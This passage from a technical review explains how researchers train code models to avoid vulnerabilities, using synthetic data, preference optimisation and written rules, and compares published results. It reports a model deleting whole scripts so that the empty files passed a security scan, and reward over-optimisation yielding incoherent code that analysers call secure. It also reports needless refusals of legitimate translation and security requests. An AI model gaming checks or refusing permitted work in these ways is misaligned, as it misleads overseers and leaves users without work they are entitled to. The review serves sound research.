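The research datasets did badly because most of their code was originally written in other languages, mainly C and C++. DeepSeek-R1 translated about 58,000 snippets into Python, but only 3% of the translations contained a flaw that CodeGuru detected. Many C flaws, such as writing past the end of a buffer, have no direct equivalent in Python.

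The third source, Rule2Code, fills gaps in the real code. For example, CodeGuru has a rule against weak password storage. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the rule's documentation, with one example that breaks the rule and one that follows it, and asked it to write a new program that CodeGuru would flag. Most attempts failed, but the successful ones covered 16 CodeGuru detectors that the other sources had missed. A teacher model can also work from a constitution, a written set of principles, instead of an analyser's rules.

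A second tool, Vul2Prompt, turned the certified snippets into about 69,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 saw the vulnerable code and an explanation of the flaw, and followed one of three strategies:

- It asked for similar code (26,000 prompts). Some requests leave the method open, such as a function that runs a system command. Others demand a risky one, such as Python's `os.system`.
- It supplied harmless but unfinished code (21,000 prompts). One prompt contains a function that sets up database backups and asks the model to complete it. The obvious way to finish gives the backup script too many permissions.
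- It supplied code that was already vulnerable and asked for an extension (21,000 prompts). In one example, a class handles website cookies with the default setting `secure=False`, which lets a browser send them over an unencrypted connection. A model that simply continues the code keeps the flaw.

### Keeping examples varied and test items out

Teacher models produce repetitive examples, and training on thousands of similar programs would teach a model little more than training on one. In Liu and colleagues' demonstration of the password rule, for example, all five programs included for inspiration are settings files for the same web framework and contain the same kind of mistake.

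The simplest way to balance examples across weaknesses is to set a quota. Li and colleagues asked for the same number of snippets for every combination of weakness and language. HexaCoder had no such quota, and its data contains 348 repaired programs for path traversal but only 21 for improper input validation. When Liu and colleagues chose 1,000 prompts to develop into more elaborate attacks, they sampled by category to cover as many CWEs as possible.

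Quotas don't prevent repetition within a category, so Zeng and colleagues also measured similarity. They converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They accepted a new request only if its average similarity to the existing ones in its category was below 0.7. However, an average can miss duplicates. If a category has 100 requests and a new one is identical to one of them but has a similarity of 0.5 to the other 99, the average is 0.505 and the duplicate is accepted. Checking the highest similarity instead would catch it. The team also asked Claude to write requests from the perspective of people in different jobs.

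Similarity checks can also keep test items out of the training data. Hajipour and colleagues removed any program that shared a function name or more than 75% of its tokens with a benchmark prompt. Li and colleagues removed anything with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7, measured as the number of fragments two texts share divided by the number of distinct fragments in both texts combined. In *Lightweight Yet Secure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair scripts in PowerShell, a language for managing Windows computers. They used a stricter definition of a match, comparing digital fingerprints of the scripts after removing comments and standardizing spacing and capitalization. This catches exact copies but misses a copy with even one renamed variable.

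None of these checks reliably catches the same task written differently. This matters because training data and tests often come from the same sources. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) warns of possible contamination in SecurityEval, a benchmark that takes examples from MITRE's web pages. Secure-Instruct's teachers worked from the same pages, so Li and colleagues removed from CWEBench the scenarios based on MITRE's examples.

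The Virginia Tech results have a similar problem. One of the team's tests uses conversations in which earlier versions of the system wrote vulnerable code, and the failure rate on it fell from 57.8% to 22.2% in the final system. But the final training data included repaired versions of failures from the same contest rounds, so some of this improvement may come from training on similar examples.

### What a clean scan misses

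As with filtered code, any flaw that the analyser misses can end up among the "secure" examples, so the choice of analyser matters. Liu and colleagues ran CodeGuru and CodeQL on code that four models had written for the same benchmark. Of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranked as most dangerous in 2024, CodeGuru found 11 in this code and CodeQL found 4. In one program, CodeQL missed the use of SHA-1, an outdated algorithm that CodeGuru flagged, so a loop that relied on CodeQL could have accepted that program as secure. This comparison does not settle which tool is better, because Liu and colleagues had chosen CodeGuru for their own system and examined only a few cases in detail.

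Requiring two analysers to agree on a flaw helps reduce false alarms but can leave more types of flaw uncovered. When Li and colleagues required agreement between CodeQL and SonarQube, 19 of their 44 CWEs dropped out. The secure-first route kept those 19, but for some of them a clean scan may mean only that neither tool had a suitable rule.

A scan also cannot show whether a repaired program still works as intended. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o repair 26,579 PowerShell scripts that an analyser had flagged, then compared 50 of the repairs with the originals by hand. Forty-eight still worked as intended. In the other two, GPT-4o had deleted everything, and the empty scripts passed the scan. One of these had been several hundred lines long and had needed only trivial changes, such as replacing abbreviated command names with full ones. At the same rate, the full training data would contain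 about 1,000 empty scripts, though a sample of 50 allows only a rough estimate.

Hajipour and colleagues filtered out empty files, which is easy to do. Catching subtler changes, like the function that shuts down the program, requires tests, and tests require code that runs. When Zhang and colleagues inspected 1,200 real PowerShell scripts for their benchmark, only 50 could run without a missing module, special permission or other outside requirement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, says the field's central bottleneck is that models need not only access to security knowledge but also the ability to apply it without breaking the program.

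### Requests that no developer would make

Some of the synthetic prompts are also unrealistic. One PurpCode prompt asks for a function that writes an access key for Amazon's cloud service to a log. Another requires outdated encryption and a fallback that skips the usual identity checks. This is because PurpCode instructed DeepSeek-R1 to give this type of prompt requirements that make a secure solution difficult or impractical. Zeng and colleagues likewise had Claude write some requests that ask for the vulnerability outright.

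Such prompts help prepare a model for attackers. But a developer who asks for a login page usually doesn't mention security, and a model trained to spot suspicious requirements may still miss flaws it introduces itself. Too many of these prompts could also make it overly cautious about legitimate work with old systems. People wrote the detailed specifications in CWEval, and two of the four Secure-Instruct models clearly improved on that benchmark, which suggests that synthetic data can still help with more realistic tasks.

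*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) tries to make the prompts more realistic. Its method, SecCoderX, starts with vulnerable code from datasets built to train flaw detectors. A teacher model generates several software projects in which that code might appear, then writes a programming task for each. This gives every request a purpose beyond eliciting the flaw, but the projects are still a model's guesses. Comparing the synthetic prompts with a sample of requests from working developers would test their realism more directly.

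## Can a model learn from preferences that no person expressed?

Much of the synthetic data described so far pairs a vulnerable program with a secure one for the same request. Once an analyser has flagged one program and passed the other, those results rank the two programs. Algorithms designed for human preference labels can learn from this ranking in the same way.

### Direct preference optimisation

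*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model directly on rankings, without the reward model and reinforcement learning that InstructGPT used.

DPO relies on some algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Imagine that reinforcement learning has found the best possible model, P*, for a reward r, allowing for the penalty on drifting too far from the starting model. One can then work backwards from the model's probabilities to the reward:

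r(x, a) = β log [P*(a | x) / P_ref(a | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the request but not on the answer, so it cancels out in the difference between two answers' rewards. The reward model's loss uses only that difference. Putting the language model's own probabilities into that loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log [P(a | x) / P_ref(a | x)] − β log [P(b | x) / P_ref(b | x)])

- x is the request, a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one.
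- P(a | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of answer a.
- P_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model must move from the reference to bring the loss down.
- σ is the logistic function, as before.

For example, suppose a user asks for Python code that looks up a customer by email address, and the training pair contains these answers:

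- Preferred (a): `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = %s", (email,))`
- Rejected (b): `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")`

Answer a is a parameterised query, and answer b uses string concatenation, which allows SQL injection. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a and 0.06 to b. (Whole programs usually have far lower probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

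Suppose training then raises the probability of a to 0.04 and lowers that of b to 0.015. The ratios are now 2 and 0.25, and their logarithms differ by 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. With β = 0.1, the value Zeng and colleagues used, the loss is −log σ(0.208) ≈ 0.59, so the model can still reduce it a lot by moving further from the reference. With β = 1, the loss would already be 0.12.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall even when the secure answer becomes less likely. If the probability of a had dropped to 0.01 and the probability of b to 0.00375, the loss would be the same.

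Nothing in the formula refers to a person. The algorithm only needs a label for which answer is a and which is b, and that label can come from an analyser, a test or another model.

### ProSec and the model's own mistakes

Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, built their pairs from the mistakes of the model they wanted to train. Ordinary requests expose few of these mistakes. In a standard set of training requests, only about 0.7% led to code that the analyser flagged. ProSec therefore writes riskier ones:

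1. Claude 3.5 Haiku lists situations in which a given CWE tends to arise in a given programming language, then works them into ordinary coding requests. For cross-site scripting, for example, the task has to involve a web page. Claude's instructions forbid it to ask for vulnerable code or to name the weakness.
2. Claude writes 10,000 requests for each CWE. ProSec groups similar ones and keeps the 2,000 most varied, at a cost of about $5 per CWE.
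3. The model in training answers each request several times, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers.
4. The same model receives each vulnerable answer with the analyser's report and tries to repair it. Repairs that pass a new scan become the preferred answers, and the vulnerable originals become the rejected ones.

Both answers come from the model itself, so training does not also push it towards another model's style. This works because models can often fix a flaw once they have a description of it, even if they introduced it themselves.

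Answers that passed the first scan can be poor choices for the preferred ones, even though using them might seem simpler. Xu and colleagues give the example of a program that lists the files in a folder. The vulnerable version inserts the user's text into a system command. Another answer might pass the scan by running a fixed example command, but it doesn't show how to handle the user's text safely.

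Training only on security pairs can make a model take unnecessary precautions. If every preferred answer cleans text before displaying it on a web page, the model may also clean text that a program only prints to the command line. ProSec therefore adds pairs for the ordinary request behind each risky one, which mark the model's normal answer as preferred and the security repair as rejected.

Xu and colleagues chose these pairs by first training a copy of the model on the security pairs alone. They then prioritized normal answers that became less likely as the repairs became more likely, since those answers were most at risk.

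Phi-3-mini needed the extra pairs to retain its general programming ability. When training included only 10% of them, the model wrote vulnerable code 5.9% of the time, but its score on ordinary programming problems fell from 42.8% to 15.3%. With 70% of them, it wrote vulnerable code 25.6% of the time and scored 45.1%.

By default, ProSec trains on all these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO reduces

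−log σ((β / |a|) log P(a | x) − (β / |b|) log P(b | x) − γ)

where |a| and |b| are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. Dividing by length stops long answers from losing simply because they contain more tokens, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead.

Xu and colleagues tested the result on 694 requests from PurpleLlama, a secure-coding benchmark, and on a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. They also trained the same models with SimPO on SafeCoder's pairs. The figures are percentages:

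| Training data | Phi-3-mini: vulnerable | Phi-3-mini: HumanEval | CodeLlama-7B: vulnerable | CodeLlama-7B: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 24.9 |
| SafeCoder's pairs | 44.7 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 27.8 |
| ProSec's pairs | 33.5 | 34.2 | 26.0 | 29.0 |

On three other models, ProSec lowered the share of vulnerable code by 7.3 to 12.5 percentage points. Its advantage over SafeCoder's pairs came mainly from languages such as C, Java and JavaScript, while the two datasets did about equally well in Python.

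Without training, Phi-3-mini could get a similar result by scanning and revising its code up to five times per request (26.3% of the code was vulnerable, against 25.0% for ProSec on the same sample). ProSec's main benefit over that approach is doing the extra work once, during training.

The analyser that labelled the pairs had also been used in earlier work with PurpleLlama, so the models may have learned partly to pass its checks. The security test also didn't check whether the programs worked, a problem that a later section examines with a controlled comparison.

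### Limiting the preference to the tokens that changed

A secure program and its vulnerable counterpart are mostly identical, but DPO and SimPO compare whole answers. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces localised preference optimisation (LPO), which combines preference optimisation with the kind of mask that SafeCoder uses.

The training pairs came from a stronger model, GPT-4o. The researchers gathered 534 descriptions of security problems from MITRE's website and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and combined them with 75 Python libraries that are easy to misuse. For each of about 10,000 combinations, GPT-4o wrote a task, a vulnerable program, a secure program and an explanation of the difference. The pairs cover 431 CWEs.

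At first, the analysers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. GPT-4o revised them once using the analysers' reports, which cut this to 12.7%. Three rounds cut it to 9.4%, but the code became needlessly complicated, and a model trained on it was slightly less secure and solved fewer programming problems.

The model first learns, by supervised fine-tuning, to write the explanation and then the secure program. LPO then reduces

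−log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ (1 − mₜ) log P(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Δ = (β / |a|) Σ mₜ log P(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) − (β / |b|) Σ mₜ log P(bₜ | x, b₁ … bₜ₋₁)

The mask m limits the preference to the tokens that changed. The term with the small weight α is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all the other tokens, and it keeps the model writing coherent programs.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time on StarCoder2-7B. They measured the share of programs with at least one security problem on the SecurityEval benchmark, and the share of programming problems solved on a version of HumanEval:

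| Training | Insecure programs (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| LPO without the mask | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| LPO without the α term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| LPO without the explanations | 12.2 | 18.8 |

Preference optimisation with the mask cut the share of insecure programs by almost two thirds, but without the mask it achieved nothing beyond supervised fine-tuning. Removing the α term made the code look even more secure. Part of this apparent gain was a form of reward over-optimisation, because the model tended to write incoherent code, which an analyser can misclassify as secure.

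The other three models also wrote fewer insecure programs on SecurityEval after LPO (15–21%) than after supervised fine-tuning (27–31%). But Mistral-7B solved only 28.7% of the programming problems after LPO, down from 37.1%, and Phi-2's share of insecure programs on the Copilot audit's scenarios rose from 64.3% to 73.9%.

LPO seems to transfer to new weaknesses better than SafeCoder. When the researchers removed every CWE that appeared in two of the benchmarks from the training data, StarCoder2-7B still wrote insecure programs only 16.6% of the time on SecurityEval. But the remaining data covered many other weaknesses, some of them closely related to those removed. Some of it also came from MITRE's website, a source of examples for SecurityEval, and the researchers used CodeQL and Bandit both to improve the training data and to grade the test. The benefit is therefore probably smaller than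 this result suggests.

### Using the model's own continuations

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, focus on "risk nodes", the points where a program could go wrong. For example, a secure C program may copy text with `strncpy`, which limits how many characters it copies. The risk node is just before that word, where the model could have chosen `strcpy`, which has no limit and can write past the end of a buffer.

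In the C and C++ experiments, a language model marked the risk nodes in 1,353 repaired functions, and two security experts marked a 15% sample by hand. The model agreed with the experts almost as closely as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.86 and 0.89 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Training then proceeds in rounds. At each risk node, the model receives the code up to that point and writes the rest. The original program is the preferred answer, and the model's continuation is the rejected one. A DPO loss trains the model on these pairs, with the previous round's model as the reference. Chen and colleagues call this tree-like self-play because the continuations branch from the secure program and the model in effect competes with its earlier version.

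Using the model's own continuations as rejected examples shows it its current mistakes without anyone having to write vulnerable code. However, the algorithm doesn't scan the continuations, so it rejects secure ones too. As the model improves, its continuations become less useful as examples of what to avoid.

On SecurityEval's 121 prompts, CodeLlama-7B passed the security checks 57.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 69.6% after self-play without risk nodes, and 75.8% after tree-like self-play. Its HumanEval score barely changed. But SafeCoder reached 73.7%, and its 2.1-point gap with tree-like self-play amounts to only two or three prompts.

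It is unclear how well the training transferred between languages, because the paper gives the same vulnerability counts for CodeLlama-7B (115 before training and 94 after) on a test in C and C++ and on a test in four other languages.

The method works best when a mistake and its consequence are close together. Chen and colleagues report poor results on use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The release and the later use can be many lines apart, and each can look harmless on its own.

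### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, use preferences to find a direction in which to move the model's weights. They start with SVEN's 803 patched pairs and train two copies of a model with LPO. One copy learns to prefer the secure programs and the other learns to prefer the vulnerable ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a task vector, a list of the changes that training made. The final model is

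W = W_base + τ_sec − θ τ_insec

where τ_sec and τ_insec are the secure and insecure task vectors, and θ, which Wang and colleagues set to 1.5, controls how strongly to move away from the insecure copy. For example, suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.48 in the insecure copy. The changes are +0.03 and −0.02, so the final weight is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.56.

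This only helps if the two copies learn different things. After supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 96% of the changed weights had moved in the same direction in both copies, probably because both had mostly learned to write the same sort of program. Subtracting one copy's changes from the other's would remove much of what they had learned about programming. With LPO, only 17% of the changed weights moved in the same direction.

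Wang and colleagues tested six models on 17 scenarios, using CodeQL and functional tests. The functional-and-secure rate rose on all six, by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points, with the largest gain on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 60.0% to 96.0%. Removing the insecure vector, which reduces the method to ordinary LPO, lowered the rate by 11.1 points on average.

The method beat SafeCoder, SVEN and DeepGuard on five models, but on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B it reached only 68.2%, compared with 79.3% for SafeCoder. The comparison favours the method, because Wang and colleagues chose θ = 1.5 for its average performance on the same 17 scenarios. Subtracting too much of the insecure vector made programs less likely to work.

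### Does the algorithm matter more than the data?

The choice of algorithm makes some difference. Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on the same ProSec pairs with four algorithms. The share of vulnerable code fell from 40.8% to 34.7% with DPO, 34.3% with ORPO, 25.9% with IPO and 25.4% with SimPO. But they searched extensively for good settings only for SimPO, so DPO and ORPO might do better with more tuning.

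Changing the data has effects of a similar size. Training with SimPO on ProSec's pairs left 25.0% of the generated code vulnerable, compared with 33.1% for SafeCoder's pairs. When the researchers cut ProSec's data to the size of SafeCoder's, the figure rose to 28.9%, so about half of ProSec's advantage came from having more data.

The LPO experiments suggest that a good algorithm cannot make up for bad data. Without GPT-4o's revision step, more than a third of the "secure" programs still had problems, and StarCoder2-7B wrote insecure code 30.7% of the time. That is almost as bad as using the revised data without the mask, so LPO needed both the mask and the revision.

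Zeng and colleagues at Virginia Tech go further, saying that refining their data helped more than adding DPO. On single requests designed to elicit vulnerable code, DPO cut the failure rate from 10.7% to 6.9%, close to the final system's 6.7%. But in conversations where a simulated attacker adapted to the model's replies, DPO raised the failure rate from 42.3% to 59.0%, while the final system's rate was 16.7%.

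The final system had much more training data from such conversations, which supports the team's conclusion. But it also had the second model that could refuse requests. The team did not test DPO on the expanded data or a single model with that data, so the results cannot separate the effect of the extra data from that of the second model.

In his York University master's thesis, *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran (2026) asks which qualities preference training can improve. He trained five open models and their instruction-tuned versions with DPO and with BoNBoN, which teaches a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. For correctness, he ran each model's own programs and paired one that passed with one that failed. He built separate pairs for instruction following, readability, efficiency, style and explanation.

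The instruction-tuned models improved by an average of 10.6% on the five other qualities and 4.9% on correctness. Results for models without instruction tuning varied more. Llama 3 8B improved by 42% on correctness, while CodeLlama-7B got 40% worse on correctness but 75% better on the other qualities. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), the paper version of this study, notes that preference training narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model. The instruction-tuned models still did better overall.

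Sivapiran concludes that gains in the other qualities are more reliable than gains in correctness, but the difference is very small for the instruction-tuned models, which improved in 53% of cases on those qualities and 51% on correctness. All the models also had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before the preference step, so that step may not account for all of the gains.

Security was not one of the five qualities that a language model scored out of ten. The results for correctness were weaker and less predictable, but they may be a better guide to security than those scores. Whether a database query is open to injection can depend on a few tokens, as correctness often does, while a program can become a little more readable in many ways.

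## How do written rules and self-critique take the annotator's place?

An analyser can rank two programs only if it has a rule for the flaw that separates them, and no analyser can detect whether a user means harm. A developer can instead write criteria for a good answer and have a language model apply them. People still write the criteria, but this takes a few pages, written once, instead of thousands of judgements.

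### Where the idea came from

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that used a short constitution of plain-English principles to train a chatbot to be harmless. The training started from a model that followed instructions, including harmful ones. If the model wrote a keylogger at a user's request, for example, it then criticised its answer using one of the principles and revised it. Supervised fine-tuning on the revisions made the model more likely to give answers like the revised ones straight away.

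In a second stage, the model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices helped to train a reward model, as the contractors' rankings had for InstructGPT. They replaced human judgement only on harmlessness, and people still supplied the preferences about helpfulness.

OpenAI published two related methods in 2024. Rule-based rewards break a policy into small statements, such as "the refusal contains an apology" or "the refusal lectures the user." A grading model estimates whether each statement is true of an answer, and a weighted sum of the results becomes part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Deliberative alignment is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The model first reasons about requests with the safety policy in the prompt. It then trains on that reasoning with the policy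 removed, so it has to learn to recall the policy.

These methods use written rules either as a standard for criticising answers or as material for the model to remember. Researchers working on code have also used written lists as a grid for generating varied training data.

### AlquistCoder's grid of topics and weaknesses

*AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, uses constitutions in this way. They built the system at the Czech Technical University for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, which PurpCode won. Each constitution is mostly a list of items along which the examples should vary, such as types of algorithm, security topics or CWEs, rather than a set of principles.

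The team divided its synthetic data into eleven task families, each of which teaches one kind of behaviour. A family can have constitutions, seeds (example requests or outlines of conversations) and templates that combine these into instructions for a teacher model. Each training example comes from three steps:

z = p(s, c₁, c₂, …)

x ~ M(z)

y ~ M(q(x))

Here, s is a seed, each c is an item from a different constitution, and the template p combines them into an instruction, z. The teacher model M responds to z with a user request, x. A second template, q, turns x into an instruction for writing the answer, y. The sign ~ means the model's output is partly random.

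The vulnerable-code family has two constitutions, a list of security topics and a list of CWEs. Suppose the generator draws "file uploads" and path traversal. Mistral Large 2 writes an upload program with this flaw, then Claude 3.5 writes a question about the program and answers it with a repaired version. CodeGuru scans the repair, and Claude tries again if necessary. If the lists had 50 topics and 40 CWEs, they would give 2,000 combinations, including many that are rare in public repositories.

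Seven families supply data for supervised fine-tuning:

| Task family | What it teaches | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic coding | Writing correct programs | Topics, algorithms and sample solutions |
| Technical conversations | Answering questions accurately | Outlines, topics and number of turns |
| Coding conversations | Following changing requirements | Outlines, topics, number of turns and order of requests |
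| Mixed conversations | Refusing harmful requests but answering the others | Which turns contain a harmful request |
| Malicious requests | Refusing | Example requests from a public dataset |
| Vulnerable code | Writing secure code | Security topics and CWEs |
| User intention | Recognising disguised harmful requests | Subject areas and types of disguise |

The family for malicious requests has no constitution. It also contains only single requests, because the teacher models' safety training made it hard to get them to generate malicious conversations.

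Each request then goes through three checks:

- A judging model corrects mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 judges the harder problems, and the team treats any problem that would take it more than 15,000 tokens of reasoning as unsolvable and discards it.
- Two filters remove near-copies, with thresholds of 0.9 for Jaccard similarity and 0.95 for cosine similarity.
- The researchers read 200 random examples from each dataset. In an early batch of coding conversations, the first four turns had nothing to do with code, so they rewrote the template and generated the data again.

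The answers go through the same checks, and CodeGuru also scans any code. Claude tries to repair flagged programs, and the team discards those that are still vulnerable.

The other four families provide DPO pairs that cover secure coding, refusals, attacks from the contest, and general faults such as answering as the user. In the most useful secure-coding pairs, Claude wrote secure code and the model in training wrote vulnerable code for the same request, so the pairs target mistakes the model makes.

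Written specifications can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Opponents in the contest sometimes supplied vulnerable code in another language and asked the model to translate it into Python. The preferred answer to these requests is a refusal explaining that the model is only for Python. A developer moving an old Java program to Python could get the same refusal, although a secure translation would be more useful.

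### What the model learned and what its classifiers added

Besides the trained model, the complete AlquistCoder system has a classifier that labels the user's request benign, sensitive or malicious. The contest version also had a second classifier that looked for vulnerable code in the answer. Results for the whole system can therefore make the training look more effective than it was.

Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of *AlquistCoder*, applied the method to Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. CIIRC's *Model Card for AlquistCoder (DPO)* (2025), from the institute that developed the model, gives results for this version with and without the request classifier. The figures are percentages, and a dash marks a combination for which the card gives no result:

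| Test | Phi-4-mini | AlquistCoder alone | With request classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code on VulnBench | 49.7 | 15.1 | – |
| Vulnerable code on CyberSecEval (completion) | 10.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Problems solved on HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | – |
| Malicious assistance on CyberSecEval | – | 39.4 | 12.2 |
| Malicious assistance on MalBench | – | 65.5 | 13.4 |

The training cut the share of vulnerable code by about 70% on both tests, and the classifier made no difference to the CyberSecEval result. The classifier had a larger effect on malicious assistance. Even after training on refusals, the model alone did badly on MalBench, a set of conversations designed to manipulate it, and the classifier removed about four fifths of the malicious assistance. Kobza and colleagues report that AlquistCoder gave less malicious assistance than Phi-4-mini, but most of the finished system's protection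 against such requests seems to come from the classifier.

The balance of the training data may be one reason. CIIRC-NLP's *AlquistCoder-1*, the project's public collection, includes about 140,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning but only 6,690 for preference optimisation, and the preference examples also have to cover secure coding and general faults. The classifier has 217,000 examples for a single task.

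The security results are limited because the team created VulnBench itself and measured vulnerabilities by static analysis, without testing whether the same programs work.

On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, adding classifiers to the contest version, an 8-billion-parameter model, raised the share of secure answers to coding instructions from 92.6% to 94.0%, but also raised the refusal rate for legitimate requests from 3.9% to 12.0%. The classifier for vulnerable code could not help much, because it missed 34% of the vulnerable programs in the contest data and flagged 10% of the secure ones.

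### How PurpCode teaches a model to recall rules

PurpCode's first training stage, rule learning, applies the approach of deliberative alignment to code security. Liu and colleagues use the request to load a YAML file as an example of what the model should learn:

1. **Sample answers with the rules in view.** The model receives the request along with instructions for analysing it, a policy on allowed and disallowed content, and hints about the weaknesses that this request is likely to provoke. For the YAML request, the hint would cover CWE-20, improper input validation. The model writes eight responses, each with a safety analysis followed by an answer. A good analysis mentions CWE-20 and says to use `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`.
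2. **Verify the answers.** CodeGuru scans the code, and a response with a vulnerability fails. Liu and colleagues keep one of the responses that pass, if there are any.
3. **Fine-tune without the hint.** The model trains on the request and the successful response. A short reminder of the general policy stays in the prompt, but the hint about YAML is gone, so the model has to learn to bring up the rule itself.

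The hints are necessary because the whole CWE catalogue is far too long for a prompt. Liu and colleagues know which hints apply because Vul2Prompt built each secure-coding request from a program with known flaws.

The stage uses about 32,000 requests, of which 12,000 concern secure coding and 8,000 concern malicious assistance. The rest are ordinary programming problems and questions about security, which help keep the model useful. Tests check the ordinary programs, and a judging model checks the answers to malicious requests and security questions.

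The written policy forbids insecure code even in an example of what not to do, because the analyser, CodeGuru, scans every piece of code in a response. A student who asks what an SQL injection flaw looks like should therefore get a description instead of a sample program. This rule makes verification easier, but many teachers would consider a description alone a bad way to explain the subject.

Rule learning alone had mixed results. Liu and colleagues measured its effect on two sizes of Qwen2.5 before the next stage, reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages:

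| Test | 14B before | 14B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code on CyberSecEval | 64.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 | 68.5 |
| Secure code on CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 54.7 | 29.2 | 71.4 |
| Secure code against university attackers | 47.9 | 59.1 | 45.8 | 63.2 |
| Working and secure code on CWEval (Python) | 48.0 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Legitimate security requests answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 84.4 | 62.5 |

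The large gains are on CodeLMSec and the attackers' prompts, which don't test whether the code works. On CWEval, which does, one model improved slightly and the other did not improve. The 32B model also became much more likely to refuse legitimate requests, although reinforcement learning later reversed this.

Liu and colleagues treat the stage mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning without it was ineffective because the original model could not write safety analyses good enough to learn from.

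### SecPI and reasoning about security without a prompt

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, start from a different observation. Existing reasoning models can often avoid vulnerabilities when a user tells them to, but they don't think about security by default. (This is a different team from the one that worked on task vectors.)

In one SecPI example, a programmer asks for a function that produces a welcome message for a web page. The reasoning model QwQ 32B inserts the username into the page unchanged, so an attacker can put a script in the username. When the prompt also asks for secure code, the model's reasoning covers security, but its code only strips spaces from the name, which does not stop the attack. After SecPI training, the model works through possible CWEs in its reasoning, identifies cross-site scripting and escapes the name so that the browser treats it as text.

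SecPI draws its problems from a general programming dataset, so it needs no collection of vulnerable programs. Wang and colleagues took a 10% sample of KodCode, which has 487,000 problems, and used an OpenAI model to pick out those that someone might solve insecurely. This left 1,327 problems, just under 3% of the sample. Many are simple, and the most common weaknesses include uncontrolled recursion, in which a function keeps calling itself until the program crashes.

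DeepSeek-R1 then solved each problem once, with instructions to list the CWEs that might apply, draft a working program, check the draft against the list and revise it. The models in training learned to reproduce R1's reasoning and code from the problem alone. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100, including the data.

Wang and colleagues trained four open reasoning models and tested them with working exploits. On CWEval, the functional-and-secure rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, and QwQ 32B improved the most, from 48.2% to 62.2%. On BaxBench, which asks for complete server programs, the average gain was only 2.3 points, and QwQ rose from about 18% to 22.0%. The models first needed extra training to handle BaxBench's format, and these gains don't include any improvement from that training.

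The share of working programs that were secure rose much more, by about 23 points on both benchmarks. This measure can improve partly because fewer programs work. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 programs work, and 20 of those are secure. If 30 work after training, and 22 of those are secure, the secure share rises from 50% to 73%, but the user gets only two more programs that are both working and secure. The paper does report a small loss of correctness. On LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming, the effect ranged from a gain of 2% to a loss of 6.8%.

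SecPI also did better on CWEval than PurpCode, which had a functional-and-secure rate of 30.9%. But SecPI started with models that were already good at reasoning, while PurpCode started with a model with no reasoning training, so this result does not show that SecPI is the better training method.

SafeCoder's training on particular repairs mostly failed to transfer to CWEs outside the training data. Wang and colleagues trained QwQ only on problems related to injection and tested it on memory errors, then did the reverse. QwQ improved in both cases. Plausibly, a habit of listing possible weaknesses can transfer to new ones if the model already knows about them, while a preference for particular tokens cannot.

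The size of this effect is uncertain, however. For memory errors, the detailed results list a functional-and-secure rate of 73.3% but a security rate of only 51.3% among working programs. The first figure can never be higher than the second, so the researchers may have swapped the two rows.

SecPI also relies heavily on its teacher, R1. It trains on R1's single attempt without testing it, whereas PurpCode trains only on responses that pass its verifiers. SecPI's training data can therefore include a confident explanation followed by vulnerable code. Wang and colleagues suggest generating several attempts and filtering them as a future improvement.

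### Critics and rules that leave the weights unchanged

Some systems use similar ideas without training the model. *INDICT* (Le, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives one language model three roles. The model writes a program, then acts as two critics, one that looks only at security and one that checks whether the program does what the user wanted. The critics take turns and respond to each other's comments, and the model revises the program using a summary of their discussion.

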